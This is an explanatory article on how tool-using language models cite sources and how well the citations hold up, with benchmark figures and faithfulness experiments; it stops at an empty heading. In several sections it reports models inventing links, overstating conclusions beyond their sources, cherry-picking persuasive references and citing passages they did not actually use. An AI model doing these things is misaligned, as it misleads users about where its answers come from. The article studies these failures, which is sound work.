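# Provenance and verifiability of results that language models obtain with external tools

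## What is there to check when a language model uses tools?

On its own, a language model answers questions from its weights, the numbers set during training, and a reader who doubts an answer has only the answer itself to examine. Developers often connect the model to tools, which are software that can search the web, open a page, query a database or run a program. An answer can then include links to web pages, a log of the searches and their results, and the code used to produce a figure. Provenance is the history of an answer, including the inputs and steps that led to it. Verifiability is the extent to which someone else can check the answer without relying on the model.

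*Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the early work, defines a tool as an external module whose output goes into the model's context, the text available to the model as it writes. Some tools act on the world, such as the robotic arm that the survey gives as an example. Others, such as search engines, databases and code interpreters, fetch or compute a result that the user can believe or disbelieve.

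In an invented example, a user asks an assistant how much a town library's loans rose. The model opens the library's annual report, reads 48,200 loans for 2023 and 53,984 for 2024, runs a line of code and answers "12%", with a link to the report. The arithmetic is correct, since the increase of 5,784 is exactly 12% of 48,200.

### The tool loop

When a language model uses a tool, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and supplies the inputs. The software around the model, called the runtime, executes the call. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The runtime then adds the tool result, such as the text of a page or a number that a program printed, to the model's context. The model continues from this longer text, either making another call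 or answering the user.

OpenAI explains the same loop to developers with a question about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a description of a weather tool. The model returns a call with Paris as the location. The application runs its weather code, which returns a data object (temperature 25, unit C), and sends this to the model along with everything that came before. The model then writes that it is 25C in Paris today. Each result carries the identifier of its call, so the two can be matched even in a run with dozens of calls.

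For the library question, the model probably goes through the loop three times. It calls the search tool with a query and gets a list of pages. It then requests the annual report and gets the text. Finally, it sends the code interpreter the expression (53,984 − 48,200) / 48,200 and gets 0.12. The model writes the answer itself, with the tool results in its context, and nothing in the basic loop forces the answer to agree with those results.

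Who can see what a tool did depends partly on who runs it. When an application executes the calls, its developer's code handles every input and output. Anthropic also runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. One request can then trigger several searches before any reply arrives, and the developer reads afterwards what ran and what it returned. OpenAI documents another variant, in which the model writes a program that calls the tools and condenses the intermediate results. Some of the selection among results then happens inside that program, so anyone checking the answer has to read the program too.

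The link behind "12%" is made in a similar way. In the setup OpenAI recommends to developers, each retrieved source has an identifier, the model writes a marker containing that identifier next to the statement, and ordinary software turns the marker into a clickable link. So the model chooses which source to cite for each sentence. A marker can point to a whole document, a passage or a range of lines. Line ranges take the reader to the exact words but are harder for the model to get right, and OpenAI suggests passages as the default.

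### Where errors enter

Errors can arise before the model reads any figures. The user named no years, so the model has to guess them when it writes the query. A search for library visits would return good statistics about something other than what the user asked about. One of the results may be a newspaper article with a provisional count, and another may be about a library of the same name in a different county.

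Poor sources were a problem from the start. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that its system, a version of the language model GPT-3 that could browse the web, sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, the system answered that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

Even if the model reaches the annual report, it may take the figure from the row for visits or the column for 2022. Its code may divide the increase by the 2024 total instead of the 2023 total, which gives 10.7%, a figure as plausible as 12%. Or the code may be correct but the model may misstate the result. A careless paraphrase could produce "Loans rose 12% a year" or "12% more residents borrowed books", neither of which follows from the result. According to Nakano and colleagues, when WebGPT was not repeating a common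 misconception, its errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information, and much less often wild invention. They did not measure the rate of such errors directly, because the people they hired to judge answers had trouble spotting the subtle ones.

The citation can also be wrong even when the figure is right. The model might attach the report's link to a neighbouring sentence about opening hours, or link the figure to the previous year's report, which contains 48,200 and not 53,984. OpenAI advises developers to instruct the model never to invent identifiers or line ranges that the tool did not return, and warns that unfamiliar marker formats produce more citation errors, particularly on hard tasks. The guide's sample instructions also allow a citation at the end of a paragraph, so a reader who finds one link after four sentences can't tell from its position which of them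 it supports.

### Links, provenance records and code

A user cannot tell from a correct final answer which of these steps went well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start their survey of tracing methods, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, from the observation that a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls made sense. To check these, the user needs more than the answer, and current systems can supply a link, a provenance record or a computation that the user can run again.

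A citation is a link or reference that the system gives as the source for a statement. The source supports the statement if someone reading only the source could conclude that the statement is true. For each citation in a searched answer, OpenAI returns the address, the title and the citation's position in the answer. Anthropic also returns the cited text, so the user can compare it with the statement without leaving the answer. Opening the library's report lets the user catch a bad source, a misread row or a misplaced link. Researchers have measured how often linked pages support the sentences that precede the links.

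The user sees the link but not the query or the pages that the model consulted and did not cite. OpenAI offers developers a separate list of every address consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. The linked page may also differ from the version that the model read, because a developer can restrict the search tool to stored copies and because web pages change.

A provenance record is a structured account of the inputs, tool calls and results that led to an output, and of how they relate. Even the simple log that OpenAI provides with a web search distinguishes between searching, opening a page and looking for a phrase within it, and usually includes the queries. With a full record of the library run, a user could see the query, find 48,200 and 53,984 in the returned text, and trace both numbers into the code. The user could then spot a wrong query or a misread table fairly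 quickly. However, the record doesn't make the annual report any more accurate, and it is only as reliable as the software that wrote it.

A user who has the code and its inputs can re-run the calculation and compare the new result with the old. For the library, this takes a second and returns 0.12. Re-running faulty code usually returns the same faulty number. If the code divides by the wrong total, for example, it returns 10.7% again, and someone has to read the code to notice the error. The inputs are also unlabelled, so the expression doesn't show that 53,984 counts loans rather than visits.

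The table sets out which evidence would expose which error in the library case.

| Error | Link | Provenance record | Code to re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong query | Only if the page is plainly off the subject | Yes, in the text of the query | No |
| Poor source | Yes, for a reader able to judge the page | Partly: it lists the other pages found | No |
| Misread result | Yes, by comparing page and answer | Yes, by comparing the result with the next call | No: it shows the inputs but not their origin |
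| Faulty code | Only if the reader redoes the sum | Yes, if it includes the code | Yes, for someone who reads the code |
| Sentence departs from result | Often | Yes | For the figure, not for the words around it |
| Misplaced citation | Yes, on opening the link | If it ties statements to sources | No |

### Verifiable, verified, true

The answer "12%" is verifiable if the user could open the report and redo the division. It is verified once somebody has done so. It is true if loans at the library did rise by 12%.

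People easily confuse these, and a row of links under an answer encourages the confusion. Suppose the library began to count e-book loans in 2024 and mentioned the change in a footnote. A careful user opens the report, finds both totals, repeats the division and gets 12%. The user has verified that the figure follows from the two totals, but the claim about lending is still wrong because the totals measure different things. Conversely, a model without tools might give the correct figure by luck, and the user could not tell from anything the system returned that it was correct. We can learn whether users do open the report only by observing them.

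### Where the hope came from

The idea that tools would make models easier to inspect goes back to a practical problem in training. OpenAI wanted human labellers to judge the factual accuracy of long answers, but judging an unsourced claim requires research. Nakano and colleagues therefore gave GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll, find phrases and quote passages. When the model quoted a passage, the software stored the extract with the page title and domain name. After browsing, the model received the question and the stored extracts and wrote its answer from them. Labellers could then judge how well the extracts supported the answer, which is much easier than judging whether the answer was true.

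Another benefit was transparency for users. The WebGPT paper argues that it is easier to understand how WebGPT composes an answer than how GPT-3 does, since the "entire browsing process can be inspected" and users can follow up the sources themselves. The paper also raises most of the concerns that came up later. Training rewarded references that labellers would find convincing, which gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick. Citations made the answers look more authoritative, and the paper warns that this could lead to overreliance, where people accept wrong answers from the system. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, WebGPT's best version gave true answers 75% of the time and answers both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than plain GPT-3 but worse than people.

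GopherCite, a DeepMind system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), made evidence quicker to check by giving a quotation from a retrieved page with each answer. The software constrained the model so that the quotation matched the page word for word. Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. Both held for 80% of answers to a filtered set of factual questions and 67% of answers to a set of questions that called for explanations.

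The same answers can score well on support and badly on truth, as GopherCite's did on TruthfulQA. Raters found 59.3% of them plausible and supported, but only 22.2% counted as truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system replied "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the format. If no page states that Red Bull doesn't give you wings, a true answer has no source to quote. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to mislead models, and the raters' comments suggest that they knew the claims were not literally true, so a gap this large is probably not typical of everyday questions.

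GopherCite also gave only one quotation per answer, and the paper notes that some claims need several pieces of evidence or an argument connecting them. The library's 12% is a simple example, because the annual report may not state the figure, and a reader would then have to divide two numbers from the report to get it.

By 2023 the hope that tools would make language models more interpretable had become a general expectation, though there was little evidence for it yet. Mialon and colleagues wrote that tools "should help" with this, and they expected the ability to cite sources to be critical. They thought a calculator would clearly make a model more truthful but found surprisingly little evidence that retrieval would, partly because so much on the web is untrue. They also warned that answers based on tools may look more trustworthy while many of them remain wrong.

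### Outside the model and inside it

The survey uses "interpretability" in a different sense from the research that now often goes by that name. Researchers in that field examine the weights and the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for a given input, and try to work out what produces the output. Links, records and code, by contrast, lie outside the network, so the user of the library assistant can check them with a browser and perhaps a calculator, without access to the model. But they don't show what happens in the model between the last tool result and the sentence that follows it.

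In the library run, 0.12 goes into the context and the model outputs "12%". The model very probably took the figure from that 0.12. But the record of calls would look the same if the model had taken it from its training data, or from a search result with a headline about a 12% rise. Wang and colleagues distinguish the graph of what happened in a run from the parts of it that support the conclusion, and point out that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it.

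A source can also justify a statement that the model drew from somewhere else. A citation is faithful only if the model relied on the cited source. Menick and colleagues state that they did not try to guarantee this in GopherCite. It would have been difficult because, although the model had the retrieved pages in its context throughout, it wrote the answer before the supporting quotation.

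## Do the linked sources support the answer?

Researchers can measure support far more easily than faithfulness, because they need only the sentence and the linked page. Their figures for commercial systems range from below 40% to above 90%, and much of that spread comes from counting different things.

### Recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that later studies use in various forms. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement next to them.

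Suppose an answer has ten statements and eight citations. If the citations fully support six of the statements, recall is 6/10, or 60%. If six of the eight citations support their statement, precision is 6/8, or 75%. In the simplest case, six statements have one supporting citation each, two have a citation that doesn't support them, and two have no citation. A reader who checks only the citations will miss the two uncited statements, which lower recall but don't affect precision.

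A system can do well on one measure by neglecting the other. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer citing every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. A ten-sentence answer whose only link is correct has perfect precision but 10% recall. They therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two, which in the example is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 67%.

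In this count, each sentence is one statement. Nearly every sentence is included, even "The Pope is Catholic", because readers differ in what they find obvious. A page fully supports a sentence if a reader would accept the sentence with "According to this page" in front of it. Sometimes two pages each support half of a sentence. For example, one may link cycling to a healthier heart and the other may link it to lower cholesterol. Both citations then count as good, unless another citation supports the whole sentence.

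Thirty-four paid raters applied these rules to four search engines of early 2023 (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat), with 1,450 queries for each. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. YouChat's recall of 11.1% lowers the first average; the other three engines averaged 65%. Recall was also higher for old Google queries with a short factual answer (63.4%) than for essay questions from the entrance examination of All Souls College, Oxford (44.3%), which the web seldom answers directly.

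The raters still gave the answers 4.5 out of 5 for helpfulness. They rated Bing Chat lowest, although its precision was the highest (89.5%), and YouChat highest, although its precision was the lowest (63.6%). The correlation between precision and helpfulness was −0.96, but it was based on only four engines. Liu and colleagues suggest copying as the explanation. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from its sources. The citations supported those sentences, but the sentences didn't answer the question. A system can therefore raise its support score just by staying close to the wording of whatever it finds.

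### Working links, relevant pages, missing claims

The newer deep research agents make many searches on their own and write long reports with dozens of links. In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers published *Cited but Not Verified*, which tested the citations in reports from 14 models.

Each model wrote its reports as an agent with web search. A parser that uses no language model split every report into sentences and paired each sentence with its links. Other software fetched the linked pages, and each pair then went through three tests. A link works if it returns a readable page. A page is relevant if a language model acting as judge finds that it deals with the sentence's topic. The page supports the sentence if the judge finds that it confirms the specific facts, numbers and dates. A claim fails this third test if the page contradicts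 it, omits it or leaves it uncertain. The third test is close to citation precision.

| Model | Queries with a cited report | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
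| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
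| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94–100% of links worked and 81–96% of pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of pages supported the claim. So a reader who quickly clicks a link and finds a page on the right subject has only weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Newer versions were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5 on support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

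Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two of the models. Between 2 and 150 calls, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while link validity and relevance stayed above 92%. The average drop of "42%" in their abstract is the mean of 62 and 22 percentage points. In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost almost four fifths of its initial score and Opus 4.6 a little over a quarter. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, declined slowly until 100, and then lost another 20. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, arguing that a model with many retrieved passages still picks relevant pages but confuses which page each fact came from.

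The paper leaves unclear how many queries each model ran on, which makes it hard to judge how reliable these numbers are. It reports 130 research queries from two existing benchmarks, but no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 83.3%, 93.3%, 96.7% or 16.7%. These rates match 25, 28, 29 and 5 successes out of 30, so each model probably ran on 30 queries or a multiple of 30. If it was 30, Pixtral Large's 51.4% comes from five reports.

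The paper gives no sample sizes for the search-depth test. Opus 4.6's figures at 10 calls, 92.3% relevant and 74.4% supported, match 36 and 29 out of 39 citations, and several of its other settings fit similar totals. If a setting had 40 citations, the margin of error on a score of 60% would be about plus or minus 15 points. A nearly steady decline over seven settings is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is uncertain. GPT-5.4's results in the main test and the depth test also seem inconsistent. It scored 47.7% in the main test, where the frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, but it scored lower at every depth setting above 2 calls.

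A bigger doubt is how much of each page the judge read. For the relevance test, the software cut pages to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. The paper does not state whether the support test used the same cut. A cut would hardly affect relevance, because the opening of a page usually gives away its topic. But if the library's annual report has its table of loans on page 14, a judge that received only the foreword would have to mark a correct citation as unsupported. Cutting pages for the support test would therefore produce high relevance and low support by itself, the pattern the study reports as its main finding. It might also explain some of the decline with depth, if longer searches lead to longer documents.

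The parser also lowers the scores by assigning a link at the end of a paragraph to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. If a model writes three sentences of background and then a figure with a link, the link is counted four times and can fail three times. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the three uncited sentences would reduce recall, but precision would be 100% because the one citation is good. Finally, people reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts to calibrate it, but the paper gives no rate of agreement.

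### Why other benchmarks give different figures

A year earlier, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported much better citation accuracy. The benchmark has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. A judge model extracted every statement that had a link, merged statements that gave the same fact from the same page, and decided whether the page contained enough evidence for each resulting statement. The linked pages supported 78% of statements from OpenAI Deep Research, 81% from Gemini's agent, 84% from Grok's and 90% from Perplexity's. Ordinary models with a search tool varied far more, from 39% for Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

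The 78% of 2025 and GPT-5.4's 48% of 2026 are not evidence of a decline at OpenAI, because the two studies measured them differently. Onweller and colleagues took some of their queries from DeepResearch Bench, but the rest came from BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to be hard for browsing agents. Du and colleagues counted only statements with a link of their own, while the PricewaterhouseCoopers parser extended links backwards to earlier statements. Du and colleagues' judge looked for sufficient evidence, which is a looser standard than failing every uncertain detail. The judges and possibly the page lengths differed too. Measuring how much each difference matters would require running both procedures on the same reports. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark of research agents, also cautions about comparing scores across settings, model versions and definitions.

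A percentage also doesn't show how many citations there were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 94% comes from about ten supported citations per task, so on average fewer than one was unsupported. Gemini's agent had 111 supported citations per task at 81%, which implies roughly 25 unsupported ones. Its reports give readers far more material they can check, but also far more citations that could mislead them.

Research agents can score very low on measures that penalise missing links. *DREAM* (2026), an evaluation of open-source research agents, gives two of them 4.8 and 1.0 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely cite a source for their claims. One of the two, built on Claude Opus 4.6, scores 58 for factuality in the same evaluation.

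For *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, experts wrote a checklist of about 39 criteria for each of 100 tasks. About five criteria per task concern citations, chiefly whether the report cites the primary documents. Scores on these criteria ranged from 42% to 65%. A report on the library could lose points for citing a newspaper article with the correct totals instead of the annual report the expert wanted, even though the article supports the sentence.

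Perplexity's own product came first in *DRACO*, which is a reason to suspect bias. However, the tasks came from requests on which Perplexity's users had been dissatisfied, and the experts had to revise any checklist on which the product scored above 90%. The absolute scores also depend heavily on the judge model. When the researchers swapped it, overall scores moved by 17 to 27 points, depending on the system. The top of the ranking stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 agent changed places further down.

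| Study | What it counts | What lowers the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences for recall, citations for precision | Missing links (recall), links to pages that don't support the sentence (both) | 51.5% and 74.5% |
| Du and colleagues | Distinct statements with a link | Too little evidence on the page | 78–90% for research agents |
| *DRACO* | Experts' criteria for citations | Mainly missing primary documents | 42–65% |
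| Onweller and colleagues | Sentences with a link, plus uncited sentences before it | Any detail that the page contradicts, omits or leaves uncertain | 39–77% for frontier models |

### Journalists as judges

All the figures since 2025 in the table depend on model judges. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The study is from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and grew out of earlier work at the BBC. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reports that the journalists rated 2,709 answers in May and June.

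Sourcing was the most common kind of significant problem, affecting 31% of these answers. The category covers information that the cited source doesn't support, answers without any source, and wrong or unverifiable claims about where something came from, so it combines failures that recall and precision measure separately. According to the EBU and BBC report, Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, and each of the other assistants in fewer than 25%. If all four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

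The journalists rated whole answers, so 31% is not comparable with a failure rate per citation. If answers had ten citations each, and every citation had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, about a third of the answers would contain at least one bad citation. But the journalists counted only significant problems, which lowers their figure because a slightly inexact citation would pass.

There are signs of improvement. In a BBC study from February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had a significant problem of some kind. The share was 37% in the later study, according to a comparison by ASIS, an association of security professionals.

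### Lost links and overstated conclusions

An unsupported sentence isn't necessarily made up. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through three open-source research systems, each of which divides the work among several agents. Searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents turn the extracts into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. At every handover, the study compared a sample of the agent's sentences with the material that agent had received.

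Agents that condensed one page at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sampled sentences. Error rates were much higher later in the process. In AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, the researcher made mistakes in 71% of its sentences and the orchestrator in 31%. The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. In about 31% of those errors, it wrote something that its material did not support. In the rest, the material contained the information, but the orchestrator had dropped the link, kept too few links, or used a note that never had one.

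Most of AI-Q's failures therefore came from references lost along the way, which developers can address. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and gave it raw extracts in place of the researcher's notes. Recall rose by 5% and precision by 3 to 7 points. Their evidence covers 20 tasks, and their automatic procedure agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, instead produced unsupported content at every stage.

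A report's links can also hold up while its conclusion goes too far. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. In one of their examples, a report concludes that a newer way of generating images looks more promising than the diffusion method behind Stable Diffusion. One cited paper reports that its model, Emu3, beat a diffusion model in a human evaluation, but a table in the same paper gives Emu3 the lower score on an automatic test. Someone who opened the link to check the claim would find support for it and might well stop reading there.

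To measure this, the authors extract a report's main conclusions and send two agents through all the documents that the report cites. One collects evidence for each conclusion, the other collects counter-evidence, exceptions and conditions. A judge model then grades the conclusion from 1 (a fair summary) to 5, and a grade of 3 or more means that it is materially stronger than the evidence. This October 2026 study includes models released since the summer:

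| System | Conclusions materially stronger than the evidence (range over four sets of questions) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These are shares of conclusions, so they don't show whether ordinary factual sentences in the newer models' reports have better support than before. The standard is also severe, and a human expert's review article might also do poorly when checked by an agent whose whole task is to find qualifications. The ranking is still informative, since every system was checked the same way. Singha Roy and colleagues suspect that the models read too little of what they cite, and note that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of its cited pages. But Luna was also among the systems that overstated least, so failing to open cited pages can't be the main reason some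 systems do worse than others.

### Supported and still wrong

An answer can be false even with perfect recall and precision, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge and the library's e-book loans illustrate. ASIS lists satire presented as fact among the faults from the broadcasters' study. A link to the satirical article would pass a test of support because the article contains the claim.

A language model may have written the supporting page. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of four search engines, in which about 16% of cited sources were AI-generated. Such pages may be correct, but if a model wrote one without evidence and another model cites it, a reader who follows the link finds only a second unsourced statement that agrees with the first.

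Measuring whether a source is reliable is harder than measuring whether it supports a sentence, because someone has to judge the source as well as the sentence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that do research, finds no benchmark that covers the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the source's reliability. *DRACO* covers a little of the last step by rewarding primary documents, though these can also be wrong.

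### Pages that vanish or change

A link that supports an answer when it is written may later stop working. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses in existing reports from ten models and agents on the tasks of DeepResearch Bench. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not lead to a page. They then looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the link as stale, because the page had existed and gone offline. If there was no copy, the model had probably made the address up.

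The mix of stale and probably invented links varied widely between models. For OpenAI Deep Research, 10.1% of links were dead, and 65% of the dead links were stale. For Gemini's agent, 18.5% were dead, most of them probably invented. Four of OpenAI's simpler search models had no stale links. In a separate set of expert questions, the share of links that were dead, counting both kinds, ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

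Where there were many stale links, they made up about 5–7% of all addresses. Rao and colleagues think stale links come from search indexes that still list pages that no longer exist, in which case the reader never had a chance to check them. But the reports were already some time old by the time of the test, so other pages may have disappeared after the answer was written. A single test can't distinguish these two cases, so the 5–7% figure is not a rate of decay. Measuring decay would require testing the same links repeatedly, starting on the day of the answer.

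A page can change while its link still works, so testing the link will not detect the change. If the library corrects its 2024 total next spring, a reader who finds 53,100 where the answer has 53,984 cannot tell whether the model misread the report or the library revised it. Benchmarks have the same problem over a shorter period. Onweller and colleagues fetched each page after the model had finished its report, so a revision in the meantime would have counted as the model's error.

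## Did the answer come from the source it cites?

If a model has a page about Berlin in its context and a user asks for the capital of Germany, it will answer "Berlin" and cite the page. The page supports the answer, but the model would almost certainly have given the same answer without it. The output looks the same whether the model took the answer from the page or produced it from training and then cited a page that matched.

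*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to separate correctness, which means that the cited document supports the statement, from faithfulness, which also requires that the document causally influenced the statement. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means putting retrieved passages into the context before the model answers.) The paper uses the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a document that fits. A model that does this by matching words might also cite a page on Berlin's nightlife, which a reader would notice on opening the link, but the reader would find nothing wrong if the model cited the page that names the capital.

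The terms vary between papers. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), for example, uses "faithfulness" for whether a citation supports the claim, which other studies may call "support".

### When the difference matters

If a reader wants a single fact and opens the link, the source only has to support the claim. A reader who finds 48,200 and 53,984 in the library's annual report can check the 12% figure without knowing how the model arrived at it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) argue that a passage can't confirm a claim that it did not produce. This seems too strong, since the annual report is equally good evidence for the totals however the model found them. But the reader has no assurance about the pages that the model passed over. If the model settled on an answer first and then cited the one page in five that agreed, the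 agreement is partly a result of how the page was chosen.

The origin of an answer matters more to a user who wants to predict errors. Suppose the library corrects its 2024 total. A model that reads the report will give the new figure, but a model that answers from memory may still give the old one while linking to the corrected report. A user who has seen ten good citations on well-known subjects can therefore infer little about an eleventh on something recent or obscure.

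Whether an answer came from its cited source also matters when a user supplies the source and wants the answer to depend on it. A lawyer who uploads a new judgment, for example, needs to know whether the model used it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) deals with a legal version of this problem, in which a model cites a real authority and describes it accurately, but its verdict does not depend on that authority. Looking up the case would not reveal the problem, because the citation and description are both correct.

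### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and ran the question again. The phrase alone contains no claim, so a model that cites passages for their content should not cite the altered passage for it.

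When the researchers planted the phrase in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else. The 57% measures how often the model cited a planted phrase in passages that were already likely to be cited. It doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of citations that lack faithfulness.

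Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and added a control that counted how often the model cites the chosen passage with nothing planted in it. For passages that the model had left uncited, this rate is zero by construction. With four words planted in them, the model cited these passages for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set that used web pages. For passages already cited elsewhere in the answer, counting any citation to the passage gives 79–90% with the planted words and 100% without them, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model cited anyway. Counting only citations on the right sentence gives 11–20% with the planted words.

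It is unclear why the trap worked so much more often on Command R+. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, but counting Qwen's results the same way would probably raise its rate from 14% to little more than 20%. Command R+ also drafts an answer without citations before writing the cited version, which might encourage matching by words.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, which is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on the citations. The study could have missed changes smaller than about 7 points. One agent was 3 points worse on the web questions.

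One of Khan and Bhuyan's cases shows how little the test reveals about where an answer came from. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. After Khan and Bhuyan appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. The new citation is clearly bad, but the passage about Ledger was still in the context, and the answer may well have come from it both times. The test shows that a citation can follow matching words, which is a different failure from answering from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more charitable reading, since they had told the model to answer from the passages and the planted words were in the one it cited.

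In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) found a mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B that could produce this behaviour. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to open a citation bracket. Whether the model cited depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The activations at the point where the model gives its answer were not among those with the most influence on citing. They conclude that citing can run in parallel to answering. Their main experiments used one-fact questions with one short document, where a matching name is a good sign of relevance, so the model may do something more elaborate with longer texts.

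### Changing the fact

A more direct way to find out whether a model used a passage is to change the fact in it. Abbas and colleagues looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared both in the retrieved passages and in the model's answer. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. The model used the passages if it gives the false number, and answered from memory if it repeats the original.

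Given passages edited to place the first iPhone's release in 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. When the passages were edited to place the founding of the Seljuk Empire in 1866, the same model still answered 1037 and cited two of the edited passages as support.

Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims whose origin the test could determine came from the model's memory. Within the Qwen family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters). In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages, so a citation does not show that a claim came from the cited source.

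These rates depend on the size of the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when a date was moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. It is reasonable for a model to reject a source that puts a modern film in the 1850s, so the smaller edits are closer to what the researchers wanted to measure. An early version of the test also left the true year in passage titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics", which roughly doubled the rates. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen's largest model produced a third kind of answer, which gave both the planted value and the remembered one and noted that the source looked wrong, probably the best outcome for a user.

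Abbas and colleagues also report that automatic support checks did no better than chance at identifying claims made from memory. They argue that this happens because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explains ordinary use well, since the page and the model's memory usually agree and a support check has nothing to detect, but it doesn't fit their experiment, in which the edited passages contradicted every answer from memory. A good check should have caught those answers, so the result is mainly evidence that the checks failed to detect changed numbers.

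### Removing passages

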